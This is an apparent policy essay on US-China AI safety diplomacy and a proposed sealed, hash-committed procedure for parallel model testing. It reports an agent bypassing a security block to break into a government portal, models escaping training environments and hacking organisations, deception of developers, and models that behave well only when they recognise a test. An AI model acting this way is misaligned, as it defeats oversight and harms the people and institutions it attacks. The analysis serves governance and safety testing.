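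Chinese diplomats have argued for years that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance, so Beijing would find it awkward to dismiss a warning from the panel. Washington could dismiss one easily because it voted against appointing the panel's members. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both supplied scientists to the UN's fallout committee in the 1950s and adopted its text.

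### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Bengio convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton, who joined later statements, has also won it.

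In Beijing in March 2024 the participants named five "red lines", or things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
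- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. A further statement, issued in Shanghai in July 2025, warned that some systems already showed signs of deceiving their developers and evading control. It called for safety assurances before deployment and for red lines that other countries could verify.

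These statements are much more specific than a general warning that AI is risky. But phrases such as "serious financial losses" are hard to turn into a test score, and the scientists had no power to stop anyone who crossed a line. The cyberattack line is probably the closest to being crossed. In simulations run by American and British testers, the most successful American models completed an attack on a company in most attempts, though this doesn't prove that they could cause serious losses in the real world. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has treated such results as a reason to halt development.

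The agreement between the scientists is also less independent than one might expect from their nationalities. Yao taught at leading American universities for decades before moving to Tsinghua, and Zhang spent many years at Microsoft. Yao, Zhang, Hinton and Russell all advised Bengio on the 2025 edition of his report. This is close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community. Such a network can warn both governments, but its statements, Bengio's report and the UN panel's work should not count as three separate confirmations.

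There is some sign that the warnings reached a Chinese audience. In October 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, quoted Hinton's argument that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. But this argument relies on shared interest and does not require agreement on how likely a takeover is.

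### Official talks from 2024 to September 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks between their governments on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In their accounts of the meeting, American officials mentioned concern about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials instead mentioned their government's objections to American restrictions on China's AI industry. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

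The talks then lapsed until May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed to a new round. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Western delegates at Geneva in 1958 did learn something about Soviet intentions. However, Chinese officials may share less if they think the Americans have come to gather intelligence.

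The first round under Trump took place in September, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported a similar verdict from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Holding the AI talks alongside trade negotiations gave them access to powerful officials, but also let either side use tariffs and farm purchases as bargaining chips.

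Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials put forward the plan for the channel before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

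Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi was asking for safeguards to keep AI under human control. Because China is behind, Washington can infer little from Xi's request about how much danger he sees.

### The incident channel

CCTV compared the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the superpowers set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline limited no weapons, and neither side had to accept the other's view of nuclear danger before installing it. The comparison is apt in that respect, though CCTV did not stress it.

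CCTV also quoted Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who leads the Asia Society, as saying he understood that the channel was already running. But in November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

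A channel between governments also depends on companies reporting incidents promptly, as one of the incidents that CCTV described shows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data met a security block, broke into a government data portal and obtained internal files. OpenAI noticed only in August, and told the Australian government on 10 September. A channel between governments would not have brought the warning sooner, because neither government could pass on what the company had not told it.

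In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides next agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. The account also wanted more countries to have a say. Agreeing on definitions is close to the work of the testing bodies, whose tests of loss of control currently measure quite different things.

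### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. This is the closest the official talks have come to discussing parallel assessments. Exchanging test results would go further, and agreeing on which results should delay a release would go much further.

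Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the summit as that round. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the round only as due that month. Abiri wanted the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government has published a list of participants, and no public account includes an American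 or Chinese testing body among them. Treasury and trade officials would need a briefing from people who run the tests in order to compare testing methods.

### Where the two governments' accounts differ

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objections to American restrictions; support for the UN as the main forum |
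| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "SI", with the next exchange "by November" | A dialogue on "AI", with the next exchange "in November" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | AI "always under human control" |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts, which otherwise match almost word for word. The two governments evidently negotiated the wording, though it commits them only to talk.

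The Trump administration calls all AI, including ordinary chatbots, "SI", short for "super intelligence". Many scientists use "superintelligence" only for future systems that far outperform people. Trump gave no definition when he reported discussing "SI" with Xi, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This may cause trouble later, because an agreement to control "SI" could be read as covering all AI already on sale or only future systems.

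The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump gave no details of the joint guardrails. Voice of America found that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation.

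### Whether the talks have led to restraint

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest limit so far, and both governments put it in writing. They probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. They could give up more under the Shenzhen agreement, but only in Bessent's broader version. Leaders could reach both positions without knowing any evaluation results, because the danger of leaving a war to a machine is clear without testing.

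Accidents may have done more than assessments to bring the governments together, though the recent ones can at most have added urgency, because the two governments had already agreed in principle in May to resume talks. CCTV described the Australian break-in and a September CNN report that an AI-assisted American intelligence report had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. According to CNN, the military had begun preparing to board the ship before an officer caught the mistake. The Castle Bravo test had a similar effect in 1954, before any national academy had reported on fallout.

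The two governments have been more willing to restrict each other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American and British testers have found that Chinese models are becoming better at hacking. Bessent concluded that his country should move faster as its rival's models become more dangerous, which is the opposite of the conclusion that advocates of restraint hope for.

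## How rival AI assessments could be run, and the objections

If the two governments exchanged best practices for testing, as Bessent suggested in November, neither would learn what the other had found. Researchers have published bolder proposals. Testers in both countries could already assess the same open-weight model independently and compare results, which would require little trust. This could show whether the two governments see the same danger. It would reveal much less about the strongest models, whose weights companies keep private, and it might not persuade anyone to slow down.

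### What researchers have proposed

The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) describes three levels of cooperation between the United States and China. At the lowest, the two governments talk but write their AI rules separately. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, told the magazine that if both sides read the same technical papers, "they may both take reasonable actions in response". At the next level, they agree on how to test models but keep the results private, so neither has to worry about leaking technical data. At the highest, they develop common tests and share the results, which would probably require inspections or an international umpire.

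Elmgren's version is the easiest to set up because it requires no agreement between the governments. But if both governments act on the same papers, they are relying on the same evidence, so the fact that they reach the same conclusion doesn't confirm it. If they instead run common tests and keep the results private, each learns something about the danger but not whether its rival is worried.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies to find subjects the two countries could discuss. The documents agreed strongly that AI should be reliable and that users should have information about the systems they use, but only moderately about dangerous capabilities and how to test for them.

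Chinese and American documents both mentioned hazardous chemicals. CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated institute, treated them as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The American documents focused more on how much AI would help somebody make a weapon. Two teams could therefore both report on "chemical risk" and measure different things. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that official talks try to settle which dangers to test for and what thresholds should count as critical. They also suggest discussing how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and criminals, since both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights.

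In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of safety research rivals could share without helping each other build dangerous systems, revealing secrets or creating chances for sabotage. They judged cooperation easier on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols (such as common rules for reporting incidents) than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

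Parallel assessments involve evaluations, which are one of the harder areas. The two sides could reduce the difficulty by agreeing on a protocol and a way to verify results, while keeping their tests separate. The World Internet Conference report also suggests starting small, with countries first exchanging methods and running some joint evaluations, and only later considering whether to recognise each other's results.

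### A sealed comparison, step by step

The following procedure is an illustration rather than any government's plan.

1. The two sides choose one American and one Chinese open-weight model and download both. Each side computes a hash of the files, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If the hashes match, both sides have the same models.
2. They agree on one danger and one threshold, for example whether a model can take over a simulated company network without human help in at least 20% of attempts. They also agree on the model's tools, its starting access and the length of each attempt.
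3. Each side builds its own test in secret, with its own software and tasks.
4. Each side runs its test, adds a long random number to its report and publishes a hash of the whole file. The hash does not reveal the result, but nobody can change the report later without changing the hash.
5. On an agreed day both sides publish their reports, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
6. If the results differ, the teams swap tests and try to find out why.

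The separate parts of this procedure have precedents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes comparing hashes to confirm that an inspector tested the same model that a developer trained or released. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes publishing the hash of an encrypted set of test tasks, so that others can later confirm that nobody changed them. The random number in the fourth step stops a rival from hashing every likely report and looking for a match.

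A government could still refuse to publish its report after seeing its rival's, but everybody would notice. Setting the threshold and the scoring in advance would also help avoid a repeat of the seismologists' quarrel of 1959.

Suppose the Chinese model succeeds in 16 of 50 attempts on the American test (32%) and in 6 of 50 on the Chinese test (12%). One result is above the 20% threshold and the other is below it. If the two tests were equally hard and the teams equally skilled, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The teams therefore swap tests, and the new scores show where the difference comes from:

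| Who runs which test | Score if the tests differ in difficulty | Score if the teams differ in skill |
|---|---|---|
| American team, American test | 32% | 32% |
| American team, Chinese test | about 12% | about 32% |
| Chinese team, American test | about 32% | about 12% |
| Chinese team, Chinese test | 12% | 12% |

When two teams' scores differ, one team's simulated network may have been easier to attack, and the teams then have to discuss which network is more like a real company's. Or one team may have got more out of the model, perhaps by giving it better instructions. In that case the higher score is the better guide to the danger, because a skilled attacker could do the same. Both causes might contribute, and the teams would need more attempts to separate them.

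### Unreleased models and the companies that control them

If an open-weight model crosses the threshold, the strongest closed models probably do too, since they are usually months ahead. But finding that an open-weight model is below the threshold would not show that the closed models are. The comparison also would not reveal whether either country was secretly training something more powerful. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress, and testing public models would do little to change that.

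The finding would also come too late to stop the release of the model tested, so restraint would have to apply to the next model. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards.

Testing that next model before its release requires help from its developer, which does not want outsiders to copy it. Testers do not want to send secret questions to a company that might train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to address both concerns. The company and the tester each send encrypted material to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that not even its owner can read it. Before sending anything, both sides check a signed hash of the enclave's software.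 The enclave runs the test, sends the tester the overall scores and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and private questions from two outside organisations, including Singapore's AI safety institute. The system worked, but China would have reason to hesitate. The method is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against the user. In the pilot these were Google and Nvidia, both American companies. Overall scores would also make it harder to investigate why two results differed.

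Governments could do more to get access if they wanted it. China already requires security assessments for many public AI services. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that the Trump administration has set up a review of models before release that is voluntary mainly in name. Companies would still find it much easier to show a model to their own government than to a rival's. Each government could therefore test its own country's unreleased models and exchange sealed results with the other, but neither could then repeat the other's tests, which would bring back the problem of the Soviet test explosion in Kirgizia.

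### Which danger to test

The second step, agreeing on a danger, is harder for AI than it was for fallout or ozone. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford University objected to the comparison in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that AI is more like nuclear winter, because it disrupts global systems through complex and uncertain chains of events. Their examples include disinformation that spreads distrust and social media algorithms that increase polarisation.

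Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. AI is a general-purpose technology, and no particular ability separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. A model that helps scientists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Companies built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. When Klyman and Piliero wrote, AI had not yet caused mass deaths. They would rather limit what states do with AI than contain the technology, and cite a 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

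The nuclear winter comparison correctly reflects the uncertainty, but it makes AI look easier to assess than it is. Scientists who disagreed about nuclear winter could argue about the same chain of events, from smoke to sunlight to temperature to harvests, whereas AI risk has no measure equivalent to the tonnage of soot. A sealed test with a 20% threshold could not measure the gradual loss of public trust, so the harms that most concern Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack are among the least suited to this procedure.

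Klyman and Piliero therefore have a stronger argument, but risk assessments are still worth attempting without a single harm to study. The UN's fallout committee made separate estimates for leukaemia, bone tumours and genetic defects, and AI testers can assess hacking, help with biological weapons and loss of control one at a time. However, agreement about one danger would justify limits only on models that pose it, which is much less than the general slowdown some advocates want.

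### When agreement is too easy

Two teams that run the same public benchmark will probably get similar scores, and their agreement will show little more than that both ran it competently. If the benchmark's questions leaked into a model's training data, both teams' scores could also be too high. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

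Separately built tests avoid this problem, but the World Internet Conference report warns that testers may reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or use different benchmarks and attacks. A sensible compromise is for both teams to run a public benchmark first, only to check that they have set up the model properly, and then base their risk findings on the secret tests. CAISI did the first step when it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

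### What the tests could give away

Knowing how to test a model can help someone improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. A realistic cyberattack test might reveal weaknesses in a country's own power grid or telephone network. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from information that matters for developing AI.

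The sealed procedure keeps the tests secret only as long as the results agree. If they differ, the teams swap tests, which reveals some of their methods. They could reveal less by swapping only a few sample tasks, or by starting with a danger that involves fewer military secrets. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Similarly, a test of whether a model misleads its users would probably reveal less than a test of whether it can design a virus.

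### Models that recognise a test

Separate tests offer some protection against models that behave well only when they recognise a test, provided that the tests are recognisable by different clues. Suppose a dangerous model recognises each team's test half the time. If recognising one test doesn't make it any more or less likely to recognise the other, it passes both in a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). If it recognises both by the same clue, such as an unrealistically quiet network, it passes both half the time, and the second test adds no protection.

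Testers can also use open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can examine what happens inside the model as well as what it writes, though the methods for doing this are still imperfect. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested this problem as a subject for technical exchanges. Such exchanges could make testing safer in both countries without requiring either to accept a limit.

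Sheehan also asked how to build test environments that can contain the models. This has become urgent. The German Marshall Fund reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. These incidents show what models do when a test fails to contain them, and give companies in both countries a reason to compare containment methods.

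### Whether assessments can keep up

Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and published their comparison in June 2025. By then Trump had rescinded the executive order that supplied much of their American evidence. An assessment of a particular model could become outdated even faster.

Testing need not take long, since American and British testers examined Kimi K3 within about a week of its release. Most of the delay in a sealed comparison would come from negotiating the rules and building the tests. After doing that once, the two sides could run the same tests on each new model and publish new hashes within weeks. They would have to replace any tasks they had swapped or published, because developers could train models on them.

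Thresholds based on what a model can do should also last longer than thresholds based on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, but acknowledges that better methods will make models trained at that scale more capable, perhaps much more. A threshold of 20% success at taking over a simulated network would still mean roughly the same thing in two years, as long as the network's defences kept up with those of real ones.

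### Distrust in Washington and Beijing

Many American sceptics doubt that China wants to make AI safer. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China expresses concern "to make the Americans look bad". People familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks told the magazine that the Americans sent technical experts, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its controls on chip exports. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization a "parallel-institution play" that would let Beijing set the rules. If that is right, China could use a joint testing protocol in the same way.

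Chinese sceptics have a similar complaint. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Some people in China fear that requests to share safety data are a trick to obtain their secrets. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. This suspicion is reasonable even if American safety researchers are sincere, because an agreement that stopped both countries at their present level would leave China behind.

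Sealing the results would prevent some manipulation, because neither side could adjust its finding after seeing the other's. Other countries could also download the models and repeat the published tests. Testing one model from each country would help too, because a team that always found the rival's model dangerous and its own country's safe would soon look biased. But either government could still order an easy test or a hard one, or publicise only the results it liked. Thorbecke argues that safety talks must stay separate from the rest of the economic contest, though in September officials held them during trade consultations.

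James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, raised a more practical objection at the event where Sheehan spoke. He said arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Lewis may be right about treaties, but his objection is also a reason to run parallel assessments, which would produce some of the missing data and need only an agreed procedure. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University similarly argues, in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), that uncertainty about AI's harms makes it more important to talk.

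### When a warning speeds up the race

The most serious objection is that both governments could believe a warning and race anyway. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Public statements make this plausible. In April 2026 Bessent told the Wall Street Journal that failing to win in AI would mean "game over", and Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

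Suppose both governments accept that a future model has a 30% chance of escaping human control, whoever builds it. If China is certain to build it, the United States faces that 30% whether or not it holds back, and holding back also means coming second. The same reasoning would apply if the estimate were 60%. But if each country would stop as long as the other did, stopping would remove the danger for both. Opening sealed results together would help because each government would learn that the other had received the same warning from its own scientists, though neither would yet know whether the other had stopped.

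Finding that out is a much bigger task than testing a model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have governments track AI chips and place nearly all large groups of them under inspection. It supports separate checks by the United States and China, so neither would have to rely on the other's word. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections might leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments currently lack the political will.

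Which danger the scientists assess may also affect how leaders respond. A military has reason to want a model that is good at breaking into networks, but reason to avoid one that deceives its operators or copies itself without permission. Misuse by criminals falls in between, because both governments want to prevent it but may want the same abilities for themselves. A comparison meant to encourage restraint should therefore include loss of control, even though tests for hacking are better developed and the two sides could more easily agree on a hacking score.
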